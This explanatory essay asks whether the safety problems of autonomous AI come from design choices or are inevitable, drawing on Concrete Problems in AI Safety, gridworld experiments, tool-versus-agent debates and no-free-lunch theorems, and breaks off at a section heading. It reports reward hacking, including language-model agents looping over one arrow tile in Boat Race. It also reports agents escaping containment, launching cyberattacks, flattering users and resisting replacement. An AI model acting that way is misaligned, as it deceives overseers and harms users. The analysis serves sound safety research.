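# Are the safety problems of autonomous AI caused by design choices, or are they inevitable?

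## The problems in dispute, and what "inevitable" can mean

AI safety research studies harm that AI systems do against the intentions of the people who build and use them. Much of it now deals with systems that act with little supervision, such as self-driving cars, robots that learn a task by practice, and software that browses the web and runs code for a user. These systems can damage things that nobody told them to protect, score well on a task without doing it, take dangerous actions while they are still learning, and fail when conditions change.

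Researchers disagree about where the safety problems of autonomous AI come from. On the design view, they arise because developers choose to build machines that pursue objectives on their own, when they could build something else. On the learning view, they come with learning from limited data, whatever the machine is for. On the computation view, which is stronger, no sufficiently general computing system, learned or not, can be guaranteed safe. The design and learning views both have named defenders, and they have different practical consequences. Replacing an autonomous robot with a program that only gives advice could remedy the problems if the design view is right, but the same failures would appear in another form if the learning view is right.

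*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists the problems that textbooks and critics still start from. It covers accidents, meaning cases in which a designer had a task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It leaves aside the superintelligent machines that featured in much public discussion and illustrates each problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

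### Objectives, agents and autonomy

An objective is the quantity or goal that developers build or train a system to bring about. For the cleaning robot, it could be one point for every mess removed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) help companies judge whether the EU's AI Act covers their products. They distinguish a system's objective from its intended purpose. An office assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department with its work. The guidelines also allow for implicit objectives, which no developer stated and an observer has to deduce from the system's behaviour. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that training produces without any designer having specified it.

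Many of the standard examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to take actions that led to high reward more often. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects this way. In supervised learning, by contrast, people label examples with the right answer, such as whether an e-mail is spam, and the program learns to label new ones.

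An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on an objective, though everyday usage is much looser. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model that directs its own processes and tool use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), whose title states a conclusion of the design view, notes that people apply the word "agent" to anything from a program that answers a single prompt to a customer-support system that works through many steps.

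Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offered a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The robot passes this test because it would learn to steer round vases if it practised in a room that flooded whenever a vase broke, stopping it from finishing. A spam filter that learned from labelled mail fails because it would come out the same whatever happened to the messages it sorted.

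Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades it from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. Autonomy differs from power. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. A program with many tools may still ask its user before continuing. An advisory system gives answers or predictions and leaves the action to a person.

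### How a cleaning robot goes wrong

A side effect is harm that a system does, while pursuing its objective, to something the objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also damage many other things in the room, such as the walls and electrical sockets, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do major damage for even a tiny gain on its task.

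Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that its designer did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. The trouble often starts with a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Under ordinary conditions a robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case in which a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects candidate designs, was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

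Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to learn from them. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common methods pick some actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without accounting for danger. Developers can let the robot practise in simulation or let it ask for guidance. Learning theorists use the word "mentor" for a person or policy that the learner may ask what to do. Amodei and colleagues cautioned that a robot may need to make too many exploratory moves, or make them too fast, for people to judge.

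Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. Strategies that suit an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) gives the example of a robot that throws out an employee's small plant as rubbish because it has never seen one. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well often in new conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. It could then abstain, declining to answer or act when a case was unfamiliar. Speech recognisers of the time were poor at detecting their own errors. After training on clean recordings, they misheard noisy ones, often with high confidence.

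The remaining entry on the 2016 list is scalable oversight, the problem of a designer who could judge each result properly but cannot do so often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones, and it can only occasionally check by asking people whether they have lost anything. Between checks, training again relies on proxies that are easier to observe, such as whether any dirt is visible.

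### What perfect knowledge would cure

Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by where in the process things went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so they would persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot that knew everything would foresee that the vase will break and that its owner will mind, but would break it anyway because its score depends on neither fact. In the wet mop and factory floor examples, the objective may be correct, and the harm comes from decisions made on too little data or with too crude a model. With perfect beliefs, the robot would behave well. Scalable oversight lies in between, because the designer has the right objective but can apply it only to samples of the robot's behavior.

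A single cause therefore need not explain every problem on the list. A proof that no learner can foresee every condition would explain why the robot makes mistakes on the factory floor, but not why it breaks the vase. The argument that nobody has to build systems that pursue objectives applies directly to the vase, but it does not settle how well a program that only reads X-rays will handle scans from an unfamiliar machine.

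*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test worlds based on this sorting. Each has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function R*, which captures what the designers want. The task is a specification problem if R and R* differ, but if they are equal, the objective is sound and the task tests robustness.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote these worlds as text and used reinforcement learning to train language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Training worked on the task that tests distributional shift, where scores rose steadily. Four larger models without this training had averaged between −7 and −55 on that task, out of a possible 40 or so. Training failed on Boat Race, where the agent collects reward for crossing arrow tiles but the designers want it to complete laps. The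 models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, their observed reward settled near 22 and their hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have scored about 50.

That is roughly the pattern one would expect from the 2016 sorting, although these are toy grids and small models, and the split was not clean. The smaller models also failed a navigation task with a sound objective, mistaking water for the goal. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the Boat Race failure partly to exploration, because the models settled on the nearest reward and never tried a full lap. A flawed objective and a gap in knowledge can therefore both contribute to the same failure.

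Even the vase accident can be classified differently. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses a later scheme, due to Ortega and Maini, which counts it as a failure of robustness when a robot vacuum breaks a vase because its training included no vases and it had not learned that they are fragile. The broken pieces would look the same in both kinds of accident, so an investigator would have to find out whether the robot would have spared the vase if it had learned this.

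Amodei and colleagues called autonomy a "possible amplifier" of the problems, along with the spread of reinforcement learning and the growing complexity of agents and their environments. They reasoned that a system that only recommends has limited means of doing harm, while one that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that more autonomy in AI assistants brings more potential for accidents from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions. But the problems can exist without autonomy or the other trends, so autonomy would amplify them rather than cause them, which counts against the simplest form of the design view. However, Amodei and colleagues also wrote that some of their problems make sense only in reinforcement learning. Unsafe exploration is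 the obvious candidate, since a system has to act in order to explore.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In the broadest sense, a problem is "inevitable" if it affects every sufficiently general computing system. Only a mathematical argument could establish this. Even if no method can certify every program, someone may still be able to certify a particular one, and a system without a guarantee may never do any harm.

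A narrower claim concerns systems that learn from limited data. Amodei and colleagues sketched one reason to believe it. Even if a learner can in principle represent any computable process, a finite amount of data lets it learn only among processes up to a certain length of description. If the process at work in the world needs a longer description, the learner's model is wrong. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on applying reinforcement learning, states more bluntly that the deployment environment will "undoubtedly" differ from the training environment. Neither point shows that harm is unavoidable. A learner with a wrong model might notice that it is in an unfamiliar situation and abstain or consult a mentor. Much of the dispute is about whether it can do so reliably and still be useful.

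"Inevitable" can also describe what people will do. A problem that could be avoided may still be certain to occur because developers have strong reasons to build the risky system. Feng and colleagues argue that growing capability does not make autonomy inevitable, because at a given level of capability developers can still choose whether the user operates the system, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its steps or merely watches. They suggest that developers keep choosing automation because the usual benchmarks measure how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. Evidence that developers will keep making risky choices would have to come from markets, law and the conduct of companies, not from theorems about learning.

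A problem can also be both caused by design and inevitable. Amodei and colleagues observed that some physical sensor or circuit has to compute an agent's reward, and that an agent with broad enough powers could tamper with it. They argued that nobody can therefore build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective. If they are right, every such agent will have this flaw, and developers can avoid it only by not building one.

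### A comparison that could tell the views apart

We cannot settle the question by studying autonomous robots that learn, because they combine both suspected causes of the problems, learning and autonomy. To separate the two, we can compare systems that learned their behaviour with systems whose behaviour people wrote by hand, and systems that act with systems that only advise.

| | Acts | Only advises |
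|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | A helicopter's hard-coded collision-avoidance routine | An early expert system for medical diagnosis |
| **Learned** | A self-driving car | A program that diagnoses from medical images |

The helicopter routine comes from Amodei and colleagues. When the helicopter is near the ground, a fixed rule overrides the learned controller and spins the propellers to gain height. The European Commission describes both medical systems. Programmers built the early expert systems by encoding doctors' knowledge so that the program could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, while the image reader learns from scans that experts have labelled.

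Failures should cluster in the column of systems that act if the design view is right, and in the row of systems that learn, including advisers, if the learning view is right. Counting failures is a weaker test of the computation view, because a system could avoid accidents even if no one could guarantee its safety.

The same mistake does more damage in a system that acts than in one that only advises, so counting injuries would favour the design view even if autonomy only amplified existing problems. It is better to compare the kinds of failure. Acting is also different from pursuing an objective. The helicopter routine acts, but it follows a fixed rule and does not search for ways to raise a score. A hand-written planner that does search would be a fairer test of the design view. By the reasoning in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper, a planner with a complete map and the wrong objective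 would break the vase without having learned anything. Some advisory systems, meanwhile, are close to acting. Amodei and colleagues mention ad-placement software that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. The software only displays ads to people, but its output affects the clicks it uses to judge the ads.

Real cases are harder to interpret than the table suggests. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) re-examined the 2016 list using several of them. M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an oncology adviser that used IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug led to a revision of the lung cancer guidelines, based on a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were not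 enough to change Watson's predictions. The programme closed without any physician being confident enough to use the tool on actual patients. This learned system failed to keep up with a changed world even though it had no power to act, and the doctors' distrust kept the failure from affecting patients.

The self-driving car in Raji and Dobbe's account is the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The operator had been distracted by a phone, and Uber's managers could monitor their operators but rarely did so. The car's software had also failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. A defender of the learning view could claim that failure as a case of shift, and a defender of the design view could reply that the car was driving itself.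 Raji and Dobbe conclude that accident investigators hardly ever blame a technological malfunction alone. They worked from a handful of cases chosen to fit the 2016 categories, so the generalisation is weak, but the board's finding supports it in the Uber case.

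## The case that the problems come from building autonomous agents

A program can work out what to do without doing it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based an early version of the design view on this point in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts that part of his critique. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driver to decide whether to take them. It has no "utility", or measure of how good an outcome is, that it seeks to maximise.

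*Tools versus agents*, a post discussing the critique, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first use a data set to calculate which action would maximise a parameter P. An agent then takes that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a user, including the intermediate outcomes it expects and other actions that would also score well on P. In the post's example, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a tool would show both to a person, who would immediately reject the first.

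Since a tool and an agent share the first step, a badly chosen P distorts both calculations equally. Karnofsky's proposal changes only what happens after the calculation, so its protection is easy to remove. A programmer can turn a tool into an agent by replacing the instruction to display the best action with an instruction to carry it out. Karnofsky himself pointed out that IBM's Watson played as an agent on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily list its top candidate answers with a score for each.

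### Whether intelligence requires a goal

If every sufficiently intelligent system had to pursue goals, developers could not choose to build tools instead of agents, and could only try to give their agents good goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished the claim that intelligence by itself mathematically implies goals from the claim that people are likely to build systems that have goals. If only the second claim is true, developers could build systems without goals.

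The mathematical claim rests on coherence arguments. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea. A trader can sell them all three swaps, leaving them with the tea they started with and three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions, one of which rules out such circular preferences, chooses as if maximising expected utility. This means choosing as if they gave each outcome a number, weighted it by the outcome's probability, and picked the option with the highest total. A machine much cleverer than people would presumably have repaired any inconsistency that people could spot and exploit, so to us it would look like a maximiser of expected utility. Many researchers also believe that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function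 could end in catastrophe, so danger seems to follow from intelligence alone.

Shah accepted that such a machine would look like a maximiser but argued that we can infer nothing from this about what it will do, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy maximises U. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function in this sense. A trader could not exploit the robot either, since it has no preferences in any ordinary sense.

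The same construction weakens the claim about slightly wrong utility functions. If U gives a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong, but the error kills no one. The catastrophes that worry researchers come from errors about a high-level concept that a machine is pursuing, so they can happen only if the machine has a goal. Shah agreed that nobody would build a brilliant machine that only twitches. He denied only that the mathematics alone, without such facts about people, could show that an intelligent machine will have goals.

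Shah's construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories, including the actions in them. Coherence restricts a machine's behaviour much more if the machine cares only about the final state of the world, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have such preferences. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against him. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour. Coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, a system with some goals might gradually drop behaviour that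 interferes with them.

Training can give a system goals, which the mathematics alone does not establish. If developers use reinforcement learning to score a system on results, they select for policies that produce those results, and a policy of twitching scores nothing. This seems to me the best reason to expect goals in current systems, and it is compatible with the design view because developers choose how to train. Shah later became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems because he came to think that reinforcement learning with large neural networks was more likely to produce advanced AI than he had assumed.

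Showing that an AI need not have goals is also easier than showing how to build one without them. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah sketched some alternatives, such as a system that interprets instructions with common sense and would not stop its user from changing them. He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule such a system out, not that he knew how to build one. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that goal-directed agents at least have a body of theory that might one day let people reason rigorously about their safety. He added that designs that keep people in the loop inherit human weaknesses, including openness to manipulation. Shah answered that a goal-directed agent's goal also has to come from people.

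An example from their discussion complicates Karnofsky's distinction. Some programs only try to prove or disprove statements using a database of facts, and Shah agreed that these seem to have no goals. But if someone asked such a program which action would maximise a certain function and then acted on its answers, the resulting behaviour would be goal-directed. A system can therefore have a goal even when one of its components does not.

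### Services, fixed objectives and ceded control

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a detailed alternative to the all-purpose agent. He argued that AI research was producing a growing range of services, each performing a task such as translating a text or designing a part. Developing new services could itself be one of these services, so AI could speed up its own progress through many specialised tools, without a single opaque machine rewriting itself. Agents would still be possible, but only as one "class of service-providing products". He gave translation as an example of a service that could surpass human ability and remain safe, because a translator can draw on broad knowledge of the world without having any task beyond translating the text.

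Drexler argued that services would mitigate the problems of controlling advanced AI but not solve them. He thought services could empower bad actors and help developers build the dangerous agents that he considered unnecessary. He also called for further study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services, so he did not assume that a design without agents would prevent it.

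Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticises the use of fixed objectives. The field's leading textbook, which he co-wrote, presents AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, 2025). Russell calls the usual approach, in which people specify an objective and build a machine to optimise it, the "standard model". If they leave out something they care about, a more capable machine does more damage to it. Russell would still build machines that act for people, but would keep them uncertain about what people want, an idea that researchers have formalised as assistance games.

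Russell's machines ultimately learn what people prefer from how people behave. Because these machines serve a goal that comes from somebody else, Shah placed them between systems that optimise a known function and systems that optimise no simple function. He thought it quite likely that a machine would misread what people's behaviour reveals about their preferences and so learn some other goal, possibly a catastrophic one. Russell's remedy removes the fixed objective but depends on accurate learning, which, according to the learning view, nobody can take for granted.

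Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, blame agents' safety problems on the control that users give up. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* ranks systems by how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths that programmers wrote, picks tools and their inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs its own code beyond any predefined constraints. Mitchell and her colleagues don't want developers to build systems at this level, and think systems that leave people some control offer a better trade-off.

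Mitchell and colleagues state that risks to people increase with autonomy. They collected descriptions of agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then reasoned about how each level of autonomy would affect values such as accuracy and consistency. They did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm. Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but define full autonomy differently. On their three-level scale, a system may achieve objectives that people set, adapt to changes in its environment, or develop objectives of its own. They oppose the last kind when it lacks responsible human oversight. A coding agent with a fixed assignment and unlimited permission to run its own programs could be fully autonomous by Mitchell's definition but not by Adewumi's.

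Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, argues that the decisive choice is how developers train agents. He published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026, after months of incidents in which agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, teach it to complete tasks with software tools, and make it behave in ways that human raters approve of. In his view, this produces a system that searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, including goals that nobody wrote down. He expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, because larger models that train for longer are better at this search.

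Bengio attributes the misbehaviour to the path that companies have chosen and writes that it "is not inevitable". He calls for effective governance and a different training framework; his own proposal, Scientist AI, would explain and predict without pursuing goals. He presents his causal account as a set of hypotheses, and part of it fits poorly with the view that design choices alone cause the problems. He thinks that models, by imitating their training text, pick up the goals of the people who wrote it. If so, some of the trouble comes from the data, before any developer has trained the model to act.

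These writers blame different design choices, and reversing one doesn't necessarily reverse the others. A chatbot that takes no actions may still have learned to please its raters, and an industrial controller that runs unsupervised may follow fixed rules without searching for anything. It matters which choice one has in mind when going through the problems on the 2016 list.

### What would remain if a person took every action

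If developers left every system's calculations as they are but had a person carry out every action, as Karnofsky proposed, side effects would become less common wherever people can foresee them. The box-moving robot will drive through the vase, but a porter who receives the same route as advice will walk round it, even though the objective still leaves out the vase. Having a person act helps less when the harm is out of sight. A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street harms the people who live there, even though each driver steers their own car and sees nothing wrong. It doesn't help at all if people follow plans they cannot understand, because they then act without using their own judgement.

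Reward hacking would still occur without autonomy, in a different form. The cleaning robot could no longer make messes in order to clean them up, but an adviser could raise its score by influencing the person who reads its advice. Bengio gives the example of flattery, which most users have encountered. Models that learn from human approval learn to flatter because people often rate text that tells them what they want to hear above text that is true. The consequences can be tragic when a model confirms a person's false beliefs.

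Drexler suggested that developers could avoid some of this by changing what they optimise. If they optimise advice for the results that follow, they favour advice that manipulates clients' decisions, because a client who ignores the advice produces no results. They can instead have the system estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option on the assumption that the client takes it. Making the client more likely to choose an option then does nothing to improve the system's score. He warned that competition might still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". Both kinds of adviser have equally little autonomy, so the client's protection comes from the choice of objective.

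Unsafe exploration depends on autonomy more than the other problems do. A program that cannot act will not put a wet mop in a socket, and it can learn from records of what people have already tried. But somebody must still find out whether an untried dose of a drug is safe. If a program suggests the trial and a doctor runs it, the patient still faces a risk, though the doctor can use knowledge the program lacks and can stop early. If nobody runs the trial, the program has no data on that dose.

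A program that reads X-rays can misread scans from an unfamiliar machine, an example of distributional shift, whether or not it can order treatment. A doctor who reads its report may notice the mistake, as the physicians in Houston did when they declined to rely on Watson. But doctors can also trust a program too much, and Mitchell and colleagues count misplaced trust among the risks of AI agents because it lets one unsafe output lead to further harm. How much a doctor's review reduces the harm therefore depends on the doctor's skill and skepticism, and the review does not prevent the program's original mistake.

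Scalable oversight is the problem that fits the design view worst. People already lack the time to check an agent's work, and carrying out every action themselves would take even longer. A cleaner who followed the robot's advice would notice the stray phone among the sweet wrappers, but would also have to clean the office. This may add little work for a medical diagnosis, which a doctor was going to consider anyway. But if people wanted to delegate a task because they had no time for it, they would still have to do it themselves.

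### Choices made outside the algorithm

So far I have assumed that the person in charge pays attention and can intervene. The Uber test car in Tempe had an operator to check on its software, but she was distracted, and her managers rarely monitored their operators.

Raji and Dobbe base an organisational version of the design view on cases like this. When they quote the 2016 proposal to sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong, they insert the words "technical AI design" before "process", which shows how little of an accident's history the scheme covers. The 2016 definition of an accident also mentions only the designer and the system, leaving out the managers who decide to test a car on public roads, choose who sits in it and decide how closely to supervise that person.

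Dobbe (2025) made the same complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing from system safety, the branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson.

The organisational version helps a company or regulator that wants to prevent the next accident, because it identifies decisions that people could have made differently. But it risks attributing every accident to design, since someone chose to deploy every system that has ever caused harm. Even a hospital's purchase of an unreliable image reader would count as a design choice, so no accident could ever support the learning view. A defender of the learning view can accept everything that Raji and Dobbe report about Uber's managers and still ask why the software failed to recognise a woman crossing the road. Better supervision might have saved her life without improving the software's ability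 to recognise pedestrians.

### Enlarging harm and causing error

Critics of the design view can point out that its own defenders trace some risks to the underlying model. Mitchell and colleagues call some risks "inherent", because the model's limitations create them at every level of autonomy, and others "amplified", because autonomy magnifies an existing weakness. They give inaccuracy both labels. A language model can state falsehoods even when it controls nothing. If it can call tools, the same inaccuracy leads it to pick the wrong tool, and its mistakes cascade over many steps. Similarly, Adewumi and colleagues argue against full autonomy partly because learning systems absorb bias and deception from human data, but a system that only gives advice would absorb them too.

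A simple calculation shows how amplification can be mistaken for causation. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, its errors are independent, and a task takes 100 steps. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Now suppose a person checks each step and catches 90% of the errors. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^100, or just under 10%. The model makes errors at the same rate in both cases, but someone who counted only failed tasks would conclude that autonomy caused most of the failures.

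Expected harm depends on how many errors a system makes, what share of them nobody stops, and how much damage each one does. Autonomy clearly raises the share that nobody stops and the damage each error does. To show that autonomy also causes errors, a defender of the design view has to show that autonomous systems make more errors per step than less autonomous ones.

An agent's errors are not independent. If it opens the wrong file in step three, it may reason from that file in every later step. Its own actions have then put it in a situation that its training did not cover, where it makes mistakes more often. A person who corrected the first mistake would have prevented the later ones. However, the later mistakes require both the lack of human correction and a model that copes badly with unfamiliar situations, because a model that coped well would recover by itself.

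The design view is strongest for failures that come from pursuing an objective, because there the choice of what to build causes the error as well as increasing the harm. Bengio points out that staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any other goal, so a goal-seeking system may resist replacement even though nobody gave it that aim. Shah made a related point about older arguments in which machines protect their goals from modification or seize control of their own reward. Those arguments depend on the machine pursuing goals or maximising reward, and they give no reason to expect the same behaviour from a program that only labels scans.

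However, such a system would keep its objective even without autonomy. A person who had to approve every step could block many harmful actions, but training would still have favoured whatever wins approval, including plans that only look good to that person.

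## The case that the problems are intrinsic to learning or to computation

The learning view starts from the fact that many rules fit any finite set of examples, and these rules can disagree about the next case. Suppose the office robot has to learn which objects to throw away and can detect only whether an object is small, whether it is crumpled and whether it is on the floor. There are then 2³ = 8 kinds of object, and people have labelled six of them.

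| Example | Small | Crumpled | On the floor | Label | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on a desk | no | no | no | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Phone on a desk | yes | no | no | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Coat over a chair | no | yes | no | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Bag on the floor | no | no | yes | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
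| Wrapper on a desk | yes | yes | no | bin | bin | bin | bin | bin |
| Wrapper on the floor | yes | yes | yes | bin | bin | bin | bin | bin |
| Phone on the floor | yes | no | yes | none | keep | bin | keep | bin |
| Coat on the floor | no | yes | yes | none | keep | keep | bin | bin |

Under rule A, the robot throws away anything that is both small and crumpled. Under rule B, it throws away small things that are crumpled or on the floor. Under rule C, it throws away crumpled things that are small or on the floor, and under rule D, anything with at least two of the three features. All four rules fit the six labels and differ only on a dropped phone and a fallen coat, so the robot can't work out from the labels which rule people had in mind.

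There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds of object, and the six labels rule out all but these four. If the robot adopts rule A, it will handle both unlabelled objects correctly if people want A, one of them if they want B or C, and neither if they want D. Averaged over the four possibilities, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. The same holds for the other three rules. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a similar table, about bowls of oatmeal, to explain a result that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, if we weight all possible labellings equally, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training set, so an algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern in its data does as well as one that extends those patterns.

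More data reduces the number of cases for which a learner has no example, but doesn't eliminate them. A robot that could detect 20 yes-or-no features could distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of object. A million labelled examples, each of a different kind, would still leave 48,576 kinds without a label.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's result depends largely on the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. Under that assumption, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others, so the theorem describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the assumption and wrongly left it to his critics to justify a different one.

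Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data look as they would if every labelling were equally likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Few random strings can be compressed much, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets, including photographs, to far below the size that random labels would need. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. Even an untrained language model with random weights is more likely to generate simple sequences. If simple patterns are more common in the world and the learner is biased towards them, it can do better than chance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011)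 had already shown mathematically that a "free lunch" exists once simpler labellings get more weight.

A weaker statement holds even without the equal weighting. Any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well a learner generalises depends on how "aligned" it is with the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that for many standard algorithms, people supply the bias by choosing which family of rules the algorithm may consider. In those cases the bias is a design choice, though developers cannot avoid making one.

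None of this guarantees that the learner will handle the dropped phone correctly. All four rules in the table are short, so a preference for simplicity hardly favors one over another, and a learner that is right about nearly everything in an office can still be wrong about phones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. In each field, a single training procedure could produce many predictors that scored equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behaved very differently in use. I know of no more direct support for the learning view among these arguments, because these programs only make predictions and had no autonomy that could have caused the problem.

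The table also suggests a remedy, which is for the robot to consider all four rules. It would then notice that they give different results for the phone, and could leave it alone or ask someone. The no-free-lunch theorem alone does not rule out such remedies, but theorists have proved impossibility results about distributional shift, exploration and proxy objectives that bear on how much they can achieve.

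### Models that leave things out

A system that acts must also predict what its actions will do. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that for practical reasons any model of a complex setting is inevitably incomplete, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it. Designers cannot list every consequence of every action in advance, and companies sell the same product for use in many settings where they never tested it. Simulators don't help much, because the people who build them leave out the same things. Users also differ in which side effects they mind.

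Several of the examples involve simple machines. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them round the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it, a danger that emerged only after the product reached Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. Avoiding obstacles was a sensible objective, but the cars' software did not account for the fact that a car can scare a gull away by edging forward. Engineers later added that knowledge.

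The argument works less well for another of their cases, in which a car drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not include people's dislike of being splashed. But if the car's objective counts only travel time, this is the same problem as the vase, and a better model would not keep the pedestrian dry without a better objective. Even with both, she may get wet if every road to the destination has puddles, because the car could avoid the side effect only by giving up the journey.

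Machines that learned nothing can also have incomplete models, since a programmer can leave a gull out of a map as easily as a learning system can. The view that the problems are intrinsic to learning is therefore partly a view about limited knowledge, of which learning from data is the most common case today. People have limited knowledge too, and a driver new to Boston might wait behind the same gull. Saisubramanian and colleagues give good reason to expect that a machine's actions will have some unforeseen effects, but this does not show that those effects will be severe or that the machine will do more harm than the person it replaces. They expect many side effects to be significant enough to need attention but not bad enough to justify withdrawing the product.

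### Why no program can check every program

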